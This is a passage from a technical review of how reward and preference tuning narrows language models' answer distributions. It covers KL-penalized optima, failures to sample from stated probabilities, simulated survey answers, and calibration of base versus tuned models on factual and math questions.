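In the earlier example, the reward multiplied the odds by 55, as if the model had seen evidence 55 times as probable under A as under B. But the rewards contained only the information that A is right 60% of the time, which the base probabilities already reflected. Training counted the same fact again, with a weight set by β. Halving β would square the factor of 55 without any new evidence. Korbak and his coauthors' derivation is still correct, because the "evidence" in it is the assumption that the model's output is optimal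 according to the reward. The resulting distribution describes what a high-scoring model would write, and its probabilities need not match how likely each answer is to be true.

An answer key provides evidence about the questions it covers. If a model learns that the answer to one of them is A and can recognize the question, it should say A every time. On new questions, a narrower spread of answers is justified only if training also taught the model facts or methods that help it tell right answers from wrong ones.

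### Several right answers and a limited model

A binary reward gives one point to every correct reply and nothing to the rest. When a question has several correct answers or solutions, the reward alone doesn't favor a varied model over one that always produces the same correct reply. Dymetman shows that the penalty breaks this tie. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. In his five-answer example, the base probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three answers are correct. In the limit, their probabilities become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps the original proportions. The loss of entropy is justified because all the discarded answers were wrong.

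A real network may be unable to represent that limit. Dymetman illustrates the problem with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The tuned model chooses each symbol by looking only at the one before it, so it can't check the third symbol against the first. It can still produce valid sequences by repeating a single symbol. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. As β fell, the tuned model's entropy dropped from about 3.1 to 0.04, although the base model restricted to valid sequences has an entropy of about 2.0.

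The same limited model ended up at a total variation distance near 0.67 from that restricted distribution, when about 0.37 was possible. However, one model that Dymetman fitted directly to the restricted distribution produced valid sequences only 39% of the time. When he removed the limitation, so that the model could represent the ideal distribution exactly, training with a very small β still collapsed. Starting from a model already tuned with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The outcome therefore depends on the training path as well as on what the model can represent.

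### Small leads and sampling noise

Even without such a limitation, training on reward alone can turn a small lead into a large one. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a model that picks directly among answers and follows the exact gradient of its average reward. For answers i and j, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate

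pᵢ(rᵢ − R) − pⱼ(rⱼ − R),

where R is the average reward. Because each term contains the answer's own probability, the more common of two equally correct answers receives the larger boost.

Sinha and colleagues say that the resulting collapse is inevitable and that the ratio grows exponentially. With equal rewards, the ratio grows much more slowly. Suppose answers A and B are correct, with probabilities of 50% and 30%, and C is wrong, with a probability of 20%. The gap between a correct answer's reward and the average equals C's probability, so the ratio's growth slows as C becomes rarer. By the time C has fallen to 2%, A's share of the correct answers has grown from 63% to about 75%. When C reaches 0.2%, the share is about 87%, but each tenfold reduction in C takes roughly ten times as long as the last. Training that stops reasonably early would therefore preserve much of the balance between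 A and B.

Their experiment used a two-dimensional grid with several equally good high-reward regions. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares each sampled reply's reward with its group's average, put most of the probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus. The resulting distribution was 0.028 away from one proportional to reward. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurred cut that distance to 0.003. In four dimensions, the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. In the earlier example of A and B, Sinha and colleagues' formula gives this correction a resting point at 0.6 and 0.4, which matches the real uncertainty.

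Random sampling during training narrows answers further. Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer model to find paths between pairs of nodes in a 100-node graph. When trained without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs. From then on, every sampled path received the same reward, and the average update favoured none of them. The number of distinct correct paths still fell until the model gave only one for each pair.

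Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen in a model that receives the same reward for everything it samples. Chance alone decides which answers gain probability, and on average the model's weights do not move. But entropy curves downward, so random movement lowers its average. If an answer at 0.7 is equally likely to move to 0.6 or 0.8, its average probability is unchanged, while average entropy drops from 0.61 to 0.59. Their proof requires entropy to curve in this way along every possible update. It also covers the case where every reply receives a reward of −1. Expected entropy still falls in that case, even though penalizing common replies most often might seem to spread answers out. The fall comes from rare but large drops, which also appeared in their experiments. Methods that make the updates less noisy, such as subtracting the average reward, slowed the loss of entropy.

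Small batches are another source of bias. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* that if samples are unlimited and all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimum under the penalty never lowers the probability of a correct answer. In practice, a batch may contain only a few replies per question. If A, B and C again have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a batch of four might contain A three times and C once. With β = 1 and each reward measured relative to the batch average, the optimum for this batch raises A to 0.56 and lowers C to 0.16. It also lowers B to 0.28, although B is correct, because B did not appear in the batch and its probability shrank when all three were rescaled to sum to 1.

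In Fan and colleagues' test, a small classifier was trained on inputs from the class "Persian" and rewarded for answering either "Cat" or "Persian". Within 500 training steps it settled on one of the two labels, and which one depended on chance early in training. Larger batches delayed this but did not prevent it. The narrowing also spread to inputs outside the training set. Training on Persian inputs alone lowered accuracy on a related class, "Siamese", and accuracy fell faster when the two classes were more alike. Training may therefore narrow a model's answers even to questions for which it provided no evidence.

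### Raters who prefer typical text

When the reward comes from human ratings, the raters' tastes can have a similar effect. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes that people prefer familiar wording even between equally good replies. It models the reward as the true quality of a reply plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β),

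where y is a whole reply. Among replies of equal quality, this is the same as lowering the temperature. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and two replies with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 move to 0.69 and 0.31, as they would at a temperature of 0.5.

The paper tested for this preference on 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had marked as equally correct. It estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another. This is good evidence that raters favoured typical text. It doesn't show how much this preference narrows the spread of answers, because that also depends on β and the scale of the rewards.

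The preference multiplies the base model's distribution by a power of itself, so it adds no evidence about which answer is true. It can change which answer is most common, because it acts on wordings rather than meanings. Suppose answer A has a total probability of 0.6, split evenly among three wordings, and answer B has 0.4 in a single wording. Squaring each wording's probability and rescaling so they sum to 1 raises B to 0.57.

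### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues titled their 2026 paper *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*. Mode collapse means that a model concentrates on one or a few of the answers it could give. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes instead that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It bases this on a proof that if the base model gives every answer some probability, the optimal model under the penalty does too.

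The proof is correct, but it rules out only probabilities of exactly zero. The split of 98.8% and 1.2% is consistent with it, and 50 samples from that distribution would all be A about 55% of the time. In practice, how far tuning shifts the odds depends on the difference in reward relative to β. A difference of 3β multiplies the odds by about 20.

When answers earn exactly the same reward, the penalty does protect variety, because the optimum keeps the base model's proportions. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) tested this in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, using 100 possible actions, of which two separate groups of 25 earned a reward. GRPO covered both groups at every penalty strength β above zero. They also tested self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees one of the model's own correct answers and guides the training.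 This method collapsed onto the group that the base model slightly favoured, whatever the penalty strength, because its optimum depends on how closely an answer resembles the sampled examples. In Wang and colleagues' path-finding task, a penalty also preserved variety but lowered accuracy on the training pairs.

On questions that a model cannot resolve, the pessimistic title is more accurate. The average rewards for two answers then differ by the gap between their chances of being right, and the penalty only limits how far the model exaggerates that gap. Keeping A at or below 70% in the example would require a β of at least 0.45, nine times the original value. That would lower the one-sample score from 0.60 to 0.54, losing about three-quarters of the improvement over the base model. Stopping training early involves a similar trade-off, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that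 explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

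## Experiments where the right distribution is known

When a user tells a model to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, the request specifies the right distribution, so the model's knowledge cannot justify giving the same answer every time. Requests for coin flips, dice rolls and random numbers therefore directly test whether a model's samples can follow a distribution.

Researchers usually report the result as a total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, a model that always answers A has a distance of ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.30.

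### One answer in 200 calls

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested OpenAI's tuned model GPT-4o by sending it each request 200 times at temperature 1. When the target was a 70/30 split, it answered A all 200 times. Told to give 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4, it always gave 1. On each of the five uneven targets, at least 98% of its answers were the same. Asked to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, it still gave one number 94% of the time.

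The instructions did affect GPT-4o's answers. It never gave a forbidden number, and when the researchers swapped the probabilities so that B had 0.7, it answered B every time. It behaved as if the probabilities were clues to the best answer. That would be the right policy if it were being graded on a single reply, but the researchers had asked for a random draw.

Raising the temperature cannot fix this. For the 70/30 target, the raw scores of A and B differed by 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. The gap was 6.5 without any instruction about probabilities, so asking for a 70/30 split made the model more one-sided. Temperature divides the gap, and 7-to-3 odds require a gap of 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, at which B would appear about once in 1,600 calls. Even the smallest gap that Jang and colleagues report,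 3.75 for a 50/30/20 target, would require a temperature of about 7.

Requests for random numbers had similar results. When asked for a uniform random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls. With 42 forbidden, 37 made up 52% of the answers. For 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. Jang and colleagues repeated the 1-to-100 request with five other tuned models, some newer than GPT-4o.

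| Model | Favourite number | Share of 200 draws | Different numbers drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

A true random-number generator would produce about 87 different numbers in 200 draws. GPT-5.4 came closest to this. Its average distance from five stated targets was 0.29, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o. Tuned models therefore differ widely, and near-total collapse is not inevitable.

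### Why seven?

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) collected 1,500 random integers between 0 and 10 from each of several versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The base models' answers were fairly even, but 7 was already the most common. In the four tuned versions, 7 was far more common, and by a chi-squared measure the answers were at least roughly ten times as far from uniform. West and Potts point out that people asked for a random number also tend to say 7. A base model could pick up the habit from human text.

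This resembles the way reward training can turn a small lead into a large one. But rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the four versions had received only supervised fine-tuning and was still much less even than its base model, though it was the most even of the tuned models.

Asking for ten numbers in a single reply made the overall frequencies much more even. The tuned models achieved this partly by avoiding repeats. Their sequences most often contained no repeats, whereas those from the base models and a true random generator most often contained three. With 11 numbers to choose from, ten random draws are all different only about once in 650 sequences, so a model's overall frequencies can be even when its sequences are far from random.

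Predictability matters more when an opponent can exploit it. West and Potts had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to their move probabilities and countered the most likely move. A player choosing at random would break even. Per 100 rounds, losses exceeded wins by 15 for the 70-billion-parameter base model, 21 for the version with only supervised fine-tuning, and 50 for Meta's own tuned version. The effect of tuning therefore depended heavily on the method.

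### Before and after tuning

Jang and colleagues compared base and tuned models from three families on five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, an even choice among five options, and two uneven distributions over five options.

| Family | Base model's average distance | Tuned model's average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

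A strategy of always giving the most likely option would score 0.54, and the tuned Qwen model's distance matched that strategy's on every target. Choosing evenly among the options, whatever the target, would score about 0.20, including random error over 200 draws. On average, the base models came no closer to the targets than choosing evenly would.

The base models did respond to the 70/30 instruction. Their distances from the target were between 0.03 and 0.15, while an even split would have scored 0.20. But all three missed both uneven five-option targets by 0.30 or more. The tuned Llama model came within 0.02 of the 70/30 target, closer than its base model. The tuned models mostly lost variety rather than the ability to follow stated probabilities, which the base models had only to a limited degree.

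One weakness of this comparison is that the base models saw three worked examples before each request, while the tuned models saw only the request in their usual chat format. To address this, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed the weights. They subtracted a base model's weights from its tuned version's, multiplied the difference by α, and added the result to the base model's weights. Setting α to 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 gives a model pushed further in the same direction. For Qwen2.5, the average distance was 0.20 at α = 0, 0.46 at α = 1, and 0.52 at α = 1.25. The gap between base and tuned models was about three-quarters as large as in the original comparison, so the prompt format explains only part of the original gap.

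OLMo-2 is an open model with a checkpoint released after each training stage, so the change can be measured stage by stage. The 7-billion-parameter base model had an average distance of 0.236. This rose to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, to 0.411 after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't measure what any stage would do alone.

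Extra training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model as the tuned Qwen and is pretrained on trillions more tokens, without instructions. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. The problem therefore comes with training on instructions and preferred replies. Supervised fine-tuning may cause it because the data usually pair an instruction with a single good response.

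The same narrowing appears in ordinary text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured a model's branching factor, the effective number of next tokens it chooses among. They took the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a model choosing evenly among four tokens at every step has a branching factor of 4. Tuned models had branching factors two to five times lower than those of their base models. At the start of a reply, the drop could be tenfold, from 12 to 1.2.

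Yang and colleagues also broke the reduction down by training stage for OLMo-2 on a story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the cuts were 14.9% and 25.6%, so the stage with the larger effect differs between the two models. Much of the drop may come from a reply's opening words. The branching factor of a large base model also fell when a small tuned model supplied words at points where the base model gave no word a high probability. Most of these insertions came early in the reply.

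However, a lower branching factor does not always mean a narrower answer distribution. The branching factor counts tokens without grouping replies by meaning, so a model that always begins with "Sure" has fewer branches even if its answers vary as much as before. Jang and colleagues' coin flips avoid this problem because the whole answer is a word or a number.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

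GPT-4o could report the distributions that it failed to sample. Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on their five target distributions. Eight asked for one draw per call, and their average distances from the targets ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. Some of these eight described how lopsided the model's earlier answers had been, named the bias, or included 20 example draws in the right proportions. The other two prompts asked for the whole distribution in a single call, either as a list of 20 draws or as written probabilities, and both had an average distance of 0.03.

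One of the failed prompts told the model to pick a random number u between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer, so that for a 70/30 target any u up to 0.7 means A. The model always converted u correctly for that target, but its values of u all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. On the even choice among five numbers, the conversion failed as well, and the model's final answer matched its own u only 37.5% of the time.

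A list of 20 draws matches the target distribution because the model composes it as a whole. Ten lists for the same target had their items in almost the same order, and the coin-flip lists tended to alternate heads and tails. When the researchers asked for a list of one, the model failed as it had before. A list is therefore another way for the model to state a distribution, and a user who needs random draws can ask for probabilities and sample from them with ordinary software.

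The distance of 0.03 is weak evidence that GPT-4o holds accurate probabilities of its own, because the request contained the target and the model had only to repeat it in another format. It does show that GPT-4o understood the instruction.

A second experiment found a similar gap in a much smaller model. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested a tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on targets from six standard families, such as biased coins and Poisson distributions. In five of the families, the model correctly named the distribution and its parameters for at least 90% of targets, but its samples were far from those distributions. The researchers subtracted the distance that a perfect sampler would have by chance, which is about 0.27 for 200 uniform draws from 1 to 100. After this correction, the median distances in those five families still ranged from 0.37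 to 0.82.

For small sets of outcomes, Arabi and colleagues also computed the model's probabilities directly, without sampling. The median distance from the target distribution was 0.37, so the error was already in the probabilities. On another 100 targets, using the known distribution to choose the best temperature for each one removed only 19% of the error, so they retrained the model.

Their results complicate the claim that models can describe distributions they cannot sample from. When this small model had to write out a probability for every outcome, its lists were as wrong as its draws, with a median distance of 0.71, though listing a distribution's values is harder than naming the distribution. The model's answers were sometimes far too varied rather than too narrow. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%, when almost all its answers should have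 been "tails".

### Simulated survey answers

Some social scientists use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, a practice called silicon sampling. They describe a person in the prompt, ask a survey question, and pool the answers across many such descriptions. The pooled answers should match the spread of opinion in the population, which is different from the model's uncertainty. Even if a model is certain that half of Americans support a policy, its simulated answers should split evenly.

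*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research on representing human disagreement, notes that a concentrated distribution may be right where the population agrees. High entropy, it adds, can reflect either real disagreement or uncertainty with no basis in the population.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a standard test built from Pew Research Center surveys, and found that model answers leaned towards the views of particular demographic groups. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2025) reported that asking a model to describe a group's opinions was more accurate than pooling its individual answers.

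Jang and colleagues tested both methods on 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point answer scales. For pooling, GPT-4o answered each question once for each of 100 people whose descriptions varied by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. A single call asking for the population's distribution, without the descriptions, was closer, with a distance of 0.22. This is better evidence of knowledge than the coin test because the prompt did not contain the target, although the model may have seen some of Pew's published results in training.

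The choice of people to describe did not explain the gap. When the researchers based the descriptions on the actual respondents to each question, pooling was no better, with a distance of 0.48. Describing the distribution did better even on the 25 questions the model described worst, with a distance of 0.34, compared with 0.49 for pooling. On questions with two to four options, three smaller open models also did better at describing, but by less. For Llama 3.1 8B, the distances were 0.18 for describing and 0.25 for pooling.

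Jang and colleagues repeated 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each, and GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 57 of them. They treat this as the same collapse as in the coin tests, but a real respondent would probably repeat an answer too. A survey simulated with 100 consistent people could match the population if those people disagreed in the right proportions. A fixed answer is wrong only when the description fits many people who disagree with one another, as a description made of six demographic facts often does. The pooled distance of 0.46 is therefore stronger evidence of failure than the 57 unanimous cases.

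Shuffling the answer options and rewording the question from call to call restored some variety, reducing the pooled distance from 0.46 to 0.36. Raising the temperature to 1.5 barely helped. Almost any added spread would improve such concentrated answers, so Jang and colleagues checked whether the new variation reflected real differences between the parties. Across 25 questions, the correlation between simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68, which suggests that the variation was more than noise. They could not explain why the order of the options should have this effect.

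A model can also match the whole population and still be wrong about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model reverses these rates. Its overall rate is correct at 50%, but its distance from the right distribution is 0.6 within each group. Checking smaller groups would expose the error, but survey estimates for small groups are uncertain, so the right distribution is known less exactly than it is for a coin.

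### Requests with many valid answers

In an example from *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 was asked to "Name a random city in the world" and nearly always chose from a few cities, most often Valparaíso in Chile. Every reply was valid, and the request didn't specify whether large cities should come up more often than small ones. For such requests, researchers can ask how much of the set of valid answers a model covers.

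Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure this with two quantities. Validity is the total probability the model gives to valid answers. Diversity is e^H divided by the number of valid answers, where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over those answers alone. Suppose a model is asked for a random US state, and it says Texas 90% of the time and divides the rest evenly among the other 49. Then H is 0.71 and e^H is about 2, so the model is only as varied as one choosing evenly between two states. Its diversity is 0.04 out of 1. The paper calls low diversity a failure of calibration, but it does not use "calibration" to mean agreement between confidence and accuracy.

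Raising the temperature increases diversity but also makes invalid answers more likely, because a model's vocabulary contains so many invalid tokens. For example, a model might give one valid token a probability of 90%, nine other valid tokens 1% each, and 100,000 invalid tokens the last 1% between them. At a temperature of 1.5, the top token's share of the valid tokens' total probability falls from 91% to 69%. But the total probability of invalid tokens rises from 1% to 61%, because the higher temperature raises the probability of each one slightly. Longer answers make the trade-off worse. In an idealized model, Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that when almost every answer must be valid, each step with several valid continuations cuts the maximum diversity by at least about half.

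Their test with US states separates what a model can identify from what it tends to output. At each step, they gave the software the number of valid tokens, but not which ones were valid, and it kept that many of the top-ranked tokens. With a suitable temperature, a tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model then reached full validity and full diversity. It had ranked the valid names above everything else, and the only problem was that its probabilities were too uneven. The method worked less well for random digits whose sum had to stay under a limit, because the model's ranking mixed valid and invalid digits.

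Variety can also conflict with what people like. In West and Potts's poetry contests, human judges picked a poem from the base model as the most original on all four topics but never as the most pleasant. Across the poems, overall preference rose with pleasantness and was almost unrelated to originality. The contests were small, with five poems from each of three models per topic, but the results are consistent with the idea that training on human preferences rewards familiar text.

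### From coin flips to facts

To simulate a coin flip, a model must turn numbers in the prompt into probabilities for its next token. Answering a factual question doesn't require this conversion, because any spread in the answers comes from what the model learned in training. A model could have one ability without the other, so always saying "heads" doesn't show that it is overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues predicted that base models are calibrated on questions where they can anticipate their own answers, and their experiments mostly supported this. Yet all three base models that Jang and colleagues tested failed to match the target probabilities when these were uneven across five options.

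Jang and colleagues therefore say that their findings do not cover factual recall. Wagner and Abend's objection also applies here, because a model tuned to give the single best reply may respond to a request for a random number as if one number were the best answer.

The coin experiments show that tuning can narrow a model's answers without making it better informed. Tuned models in all three families varied less than their base models even on a fair coin, where there is nothing to know. Lower variation on factual questions therefore does not by itself show that tuning helped a model use its knowledge. The size of the effect on coins also cannot be used to estimate its size on facts, because a distance of 0.54 from a stated target does not indicate how often a unanimous factual answer is wrong. Measuring that requires questions with an answer key.

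## Tests on questions with one right answer, before and after tuning

When questions have one right answer, researchers can compare how often a model gives an answer with how often such answers are right. Asking a base model and its tuned version the same questions shows whether tuning changed how closely the two rates match. In most of these comparisons, the tuned model was more overconfident, but the effect varied widely in size, and a few tuned models were better calibrated than their base models.

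### Early results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included calibration plots for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, but the match was much worse after tuning. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), Xiao, Hou and colleagues measured expected calibration errors of 14% to 20% in other models tuned on human preferences.

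Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a year before OpenAI. Their model looked badly calibrated after tuning on human feedback, but raising its temperature largely fixed this. For example, if a tuned model gives one option 97% and the other three 1% each, raising the temperature to 2 lowers the leading option to 77%. It still leads, so the model's top choice, and therefore its accuracy, stays the same.

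The repair suggests that tuning had exaggerated the model's probabilities by a similar factor on most questions. If tuning had erased the difference between questions the model knew and questions it was guessing at, no single temperature could have restored it. But a moderate increase in temperature is not always enough. GPT-4o would have needed a temperature of about 17 to produce a 70/30 split on request.

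Both teams used multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter and researchers can read its probability directly. For open-ended questions, researchers have to sample answers and group them.

### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, with more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The factual questions came from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, whose questions OpenAI selected to be hard for its own models. The math problems came from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly at competition level.

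The researchers measured confidence as the share of 50 samples, drawn at temperature 1, that gave the most frequent answer. They prompted the model to answer with a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or, on the mathematical questions only, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer (chain of thought). Every prompt included five worked examples in the requested style. Given only a question, a base model may not answer it.

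Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration error had no visible relationship with accuracy. A small base model gets fewer questions right than a large one, so if both are calibrated, the small one must spread its answers more widely, as it should if the spread comes from ignorance.

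Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Overconfidence is greatest when a model always gives the same answer to a question. Its confidence is then 100%, so its calibration error equals its error rate. If it gets 40% of a hard dataset right, its calibration error is 60 percentage points. If it gets 95% of an easy dataset right, the calibration error is 5 points, even though its samples vary just as little.

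Most of these comparisons use finished models that went through several stages of training. To separate the stages, Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, which covers supervised fine-tuning but not DPO. However, the test compared versions of only one model, and in the OLMo-2 models supervised fine-tuning alone made answers to requests for random draws noticeably less varied.

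### Why reasoning aloud made base models underconfident

Base models that were calibrated when they answered math questions immediately were underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most frequent of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it made up well below 100% of them.

Suppose each attempt at a problem reaches the right answer 60% of the time, and the failed attempts make different slips and reach different wrong numbers. Among 50 samples, the right answer will have about 30 votes and no wrong answer will have more than a few. Measured by share of votes, the model's confidence is 60%, but the majority answer is right nearly every time. The spread comes from careless working and is little evidence of which answer is correct. The 60% is therefore accurate for someone who reads only one reply, but far too low for someone who takes a vote.

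Under the theory, good calibration requires a model to be able to predict its own answers in advance, so poor calibration was expected here. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this ability on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles. The predictions were worst for the chain-of-thought prompts and for the smallest model writing full sentences, and calibration errors were also high in these cases.

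Tuned models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. Reasoning therefore doesn't consistently make models underconfident or overconfident, and isolating its effect requires comparing the same model with and without it.

### When all the samples agree

Overconfidence is hardest to detect when the samples don't vary. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) counted how often this happens on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by drawing ten samples at temperature 1 for each of 200 questions and grouping similar replies.

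| Model | Questions with all ten replies in one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 5.5% | 7.3 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 1.0% | 7.9 |
| Zephyr 7B, base | 0.0% | 9.3 |
| Zephyr 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.6 |
| Zephyr 7B, then DPO | 4.0% | 8.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 0.0% | 9.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.0 |
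| Tulu 3 8B, then DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.3 |

The collapse is severe in Qwen3-14B and far smaller in the other families. Zephyr, tuned from Mistral 7B, and Tulu 3, tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, both went through DPO, so DPO alone does not produce a collapse as large as Qwen's.

These figures depend heavily on the grouping method, which compared the letters in the replies, not their meaning. Long replies can agree completely and still share too few letter sequences to be grouped together. On 50 of the questions, tuned Qwen3-14B's replies formed a single group 32% of the time when limited to 40 tokens, and 8% when limited to 200. For tuned Mistral 7B, the single-group rate rises from 1.0% to 78% or 92% on a 50-question subset, depending on the software, when replies are grouped using numerical representations of their meaning. Mistral's answers may therefore be as consistent as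 Qwen's, with only the phrasing more varied.

Grouping answers by meaning also has problems. The two programs that produced the 78% and 92% figures hardly agreed about which questions had varied answers, with a correlation of 0.03 between their group counts. Two programs that both detected meaning should mostly pick out the same questions, so the low correlation is a reason to distrust at least one of them, although Liu considers it a sign that the finding has independent support.

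The base model's variety also needs checking before anyone treats it as an accurate baseline. When ten replies fall into nine groups, the most common answer has only two votes, a confidence of 20%. That would be right if the model's most common answers were correct a fifth of the time, but the variety would be noise if the model had learned the answer and its replies strayed from the question or worded the same fact differently. Liu looked at examples and judged them factually meaningful, but counting groups cannot show whether the variety reflects real uncertainty. Nakkiran and colleagues provide better evidence that it does, because they compared a base model's spread with an answer key.

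Liu also reports that on questions where all the samples agreed, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The result had to be 0.5, because semantic entropy is zero on every such question, so right and wrong answers tie. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also reports exactly 0.5 for two models on two datasets.

Measuring how often unanimous answers are wrong takes an experiment, and the rate varied by model and dataset in the results that Ma and colleagues report. Their precision figures imply that about 44% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were wrong on a Chinese dataset and 25% on TriviaQA. For ERNIE-21B, a model from Baidu, they imply 23% and 14%.

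A model's internal numbers can weakly indicate whether its answer is correct even when all its samples agree. Liu measured how uncertain a model was about each token while it wrote its single most likely reply. On questions where all ten samples agreed, this measure gave an AUROC of 0.60. Ma and colleagues used the model's raw token scores, before their conversion into probabilities, and reached 0.59 to 0.67.

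### Errors repeated in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeats when asked again. They took a model's most likely reply to each question, drew 15 more samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 replies had the same meaning. The nine models were tuned versions of Qwen and Llama with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the questions came from TriviaQA and the science test SciQ.

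Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models grow, a larger share of their remaining errors therefore can't be detected by asking the same question again.

Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which inflates their count of consistent errors. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time. Fifteen samples would all be wrong about 21% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to nearly 99%, and all 15 would be wrong about 83% of the time. Some of the errors they counted would therefore have shown variation under the sampling that Nakkiran and colleagues used. Tan and colleagues also didn't test base models, so their trend with size can't show whether tuning caused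 the errors. They suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training as possible causes, but they didn't test either.

For self-consistent errors, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. The first range is low mostly because Tan and colleagues selected errors that did not vary across samples, whereas some of the right answers did vary.

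A better way to test whether a model has internal information about its errors is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts errors from the model's activations. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same dataset, its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on other errors. Self-consistent errors were therefore harder to detect even from activations, but the probe still detected them well above chance.

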